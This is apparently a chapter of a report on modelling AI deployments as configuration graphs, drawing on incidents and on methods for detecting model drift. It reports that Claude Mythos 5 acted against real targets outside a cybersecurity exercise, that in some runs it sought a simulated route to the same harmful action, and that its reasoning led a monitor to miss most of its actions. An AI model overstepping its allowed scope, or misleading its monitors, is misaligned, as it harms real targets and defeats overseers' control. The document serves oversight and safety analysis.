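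The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed each piece of output from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. The researchers also reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs both with and without the stronger evidence. When told unambiguously that it was on the public internet, the model stopped pursuing the original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

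Reminders of the exercise's limits worked best when they were recent. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a reminder at the top of the prompt is a much weaker safeguard than a blocked network connection.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it usually continued in reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Replacing Mythos 5 with either newer model would therefore make harm less likely, but the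 configuration would still be hazardous.

During training, Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. A transition graph could have included this choice as an edge with a guard, but the guard would have allowed it because the safety tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within its limits.

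The incidents also show that a node should record what a monitor reads as well as whether it is running. Anthropic found that one of its offline monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 was a production failure, and far less serious. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives enough dates to draw its path on the graph. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort because the product sometimes seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn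 as well, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things. On 16 April, the company added strict length limits to the system prompt. It reversed or fixed each change after complaints and further testing.

| Period | Default effort | Bug that discards reasoning | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4–26 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–7 April | Medium | Yes | No |
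| 7–10 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–16 April | High | No | No |
| 16–20 April | High | No | Yes |
| After 20 April | High | No | No |

Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April, had an even higher default. If everything else had stayed fixed, the path would have had six edges and visited five of the eight possible configurations. At least one of the three problems was present on 41 of the 47 days between the first change and the last repair. The problems did not affect every user at once, because a session reached the forgetful configuration only after its user had left it idle for an hour.

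Anthropic had tested the change in reasoning effort and found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but it misjudged which one users would prefer. A more complete graph wouldn't have helped. Adding the length limits was also a known edge, but the evidence for the new node's label was poor because the limits had passed weeks of testing on too narrow a set of tasks. When the company later removed prompt lines one at a time and tested on a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

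The reasoning bug comes closest to a missing edge. The record would have read "clears old reasoning once", but the software cleared it repeatedly. The change passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Staff were using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026), so their use of the product was evidence about other nodes. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. Hourly checks of the settings might also have missed the bug unless they measured how much reasoning each session still contained.

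This path is easy to draw now because Anthropic has named the three causes. An analyst in February would have had to pick those three fields out of everything in the product without knowing which would matter. The table therefore does not show that anyone would have drawn the right graph beforehand. Neither does the table of evaluation fields, although internet access is so obvious a field for a cybersecurity test that leaving it out would be hard to excuse.

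A fairer test uses a copy of the graph saved before the incident. Someone who doesn't know the incident's cause searches the graph and lists the most worrying paths. The company then checks whether the graph already included the relevant field, edge and hazard label, and how many other paths ranked as high. The number of other paths matters because a graph that marked half of all configurations as hazardous would flag many incidents in advance without helping anyone prevent them.

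### Changes on the provider's side

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend running a regression set continuously, not only before releases, to catch model updates that a provider doesn't announce. Comparing answers word for word won't work, because the same model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

Small changes take many runs to detect. Suppose a model passes 80% of a company's tests and an unannounced update lowers this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 2,940 runs before the change and as many after it. At 100 runs a day, each set takes about a month. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes only about 80 runs before and 80 after. Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce these numbers, but only if the old version is still available.

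Large records of ordinary use can also reveal a change in behaviour. During the Claude Code episode, Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ points out that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, though the symptoms the two describe match closely. An audit like this can't identify which setting caused the change.

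Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose an automatic version for banks that run many agents. A separate program turns the reasoning text from each run into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Let g be the average vector from approved test runs and p the average from the latest 100 live runs. The drift is

D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| |p|),

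which is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. A person reviews the agent when D passes a threshold. If D exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or a smaller excess goes unresolved for too long, the system takes the agent offline.

The threshold has to allow for chance variation in both averages. For the riskiest agents, g comes from 500 runs and p from 100, so the variation is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut splits the 500 test runs into halves and measures how much they differ, which gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 and makes the threshold too low. In the simulation, this caused unchanged agents to set off a warning about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With the correct calculation, all ten unchanged agents stayed below the threshold, and all seven altered ones exceeded it by a factor of 3.3 to 8.3.

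These results come from artificial vectors, with no language model involved, and the simulated drift was large. They show that the corrected threshold works as intended, but not that it would detect a real provider's update. The method also needs the reasoning text, which some providers don't release in full. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

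### Suspending an agent until it passes again

Narayanan and Nagaraj's system suspends every affected agent when a provider announces a new version, without waiting for drift to appear, and labels it "pending revalidation". It discards the old average and the recent live runs, since they describe the previous model. The agent must then pass its full set of tests again, which also produce a new average and threshold. Agents in the two higher risk tiers can't get a waiver. An unapproved change to the system prompt also suspends an agent until somebody reviews it.

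The suspension rule follows from the earlier finding that most behavioural results no longer hold after a change of model, and it is a useful default for companies that tend to postpone retesting. But the suspension comes after the change, so it isn't a guard on the provider's edge. The system checks the provider's current version every hour for the riskiest agents, every day for the middle tier and every week for the rest. A low-risk agent could therefore run for almost a week on a model that nobody has tested. If the provider changes the model without changing the version label, the rule isn't triggered, and the company has to rely on the drift measure.

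Suspending an agent also creates a configuration that needs its own hazard label. In the simulated bank, a failed agent blocks every agent that depends on its output. When the agent that executes trades fails, the system blocks six others, including those that monitor position limits and send alerts about breaches. New trades stop, but the bank still holds its existing positions and has less oversight of them. A provider's release could cause wider disruption, because it would simultaneously suspend every agent that uses that model. The company should decide in advance which people or simpler programs will take over the monitoring, and rehearse the handover.

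### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can use four questions to judge whether a graph is still good enough to support the next decision.

1. *How many observed changes match an edge?* The reviewer should take the changes from readings of the live system, because engineers' change forms leave out whatever nobody reported. If 57 of 60 changes match, the other three need an explanation and probably new edges. Even a perfect score on 60 changes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 5% of changes having no edge.

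2. *How old is the evidence for each hazard label?* Each label needs the date of its test, the model version at the time, and the outside facts it relied on, such as an unused company name. It should expire on a set date or when one of those facts changes, whichever comes first. Rechecking can find a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its production training environments for about a month to review them, and flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration.

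3. *Which live states remain unexplained?* Every reading that matched no node, or that the search had ruled out, should stay on a list with a date and a named person responsible. Until somebody finds the cause, the node counts as unknown. "False alarm" should need written evidence and a second signature, because Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about training environments.

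4. *When did somebody last rehearse each rollback?* The rehearsal should use a copy of the live system with its accumulated memory, and record how long the rollback took and what it left behind. The agent should then resume ordinary work and go through the tests again, because, as Chen and colleagues warn, a bad influence can resurface later. If a rollback has no recent rehearsal, its edge doesn't count as a way back.
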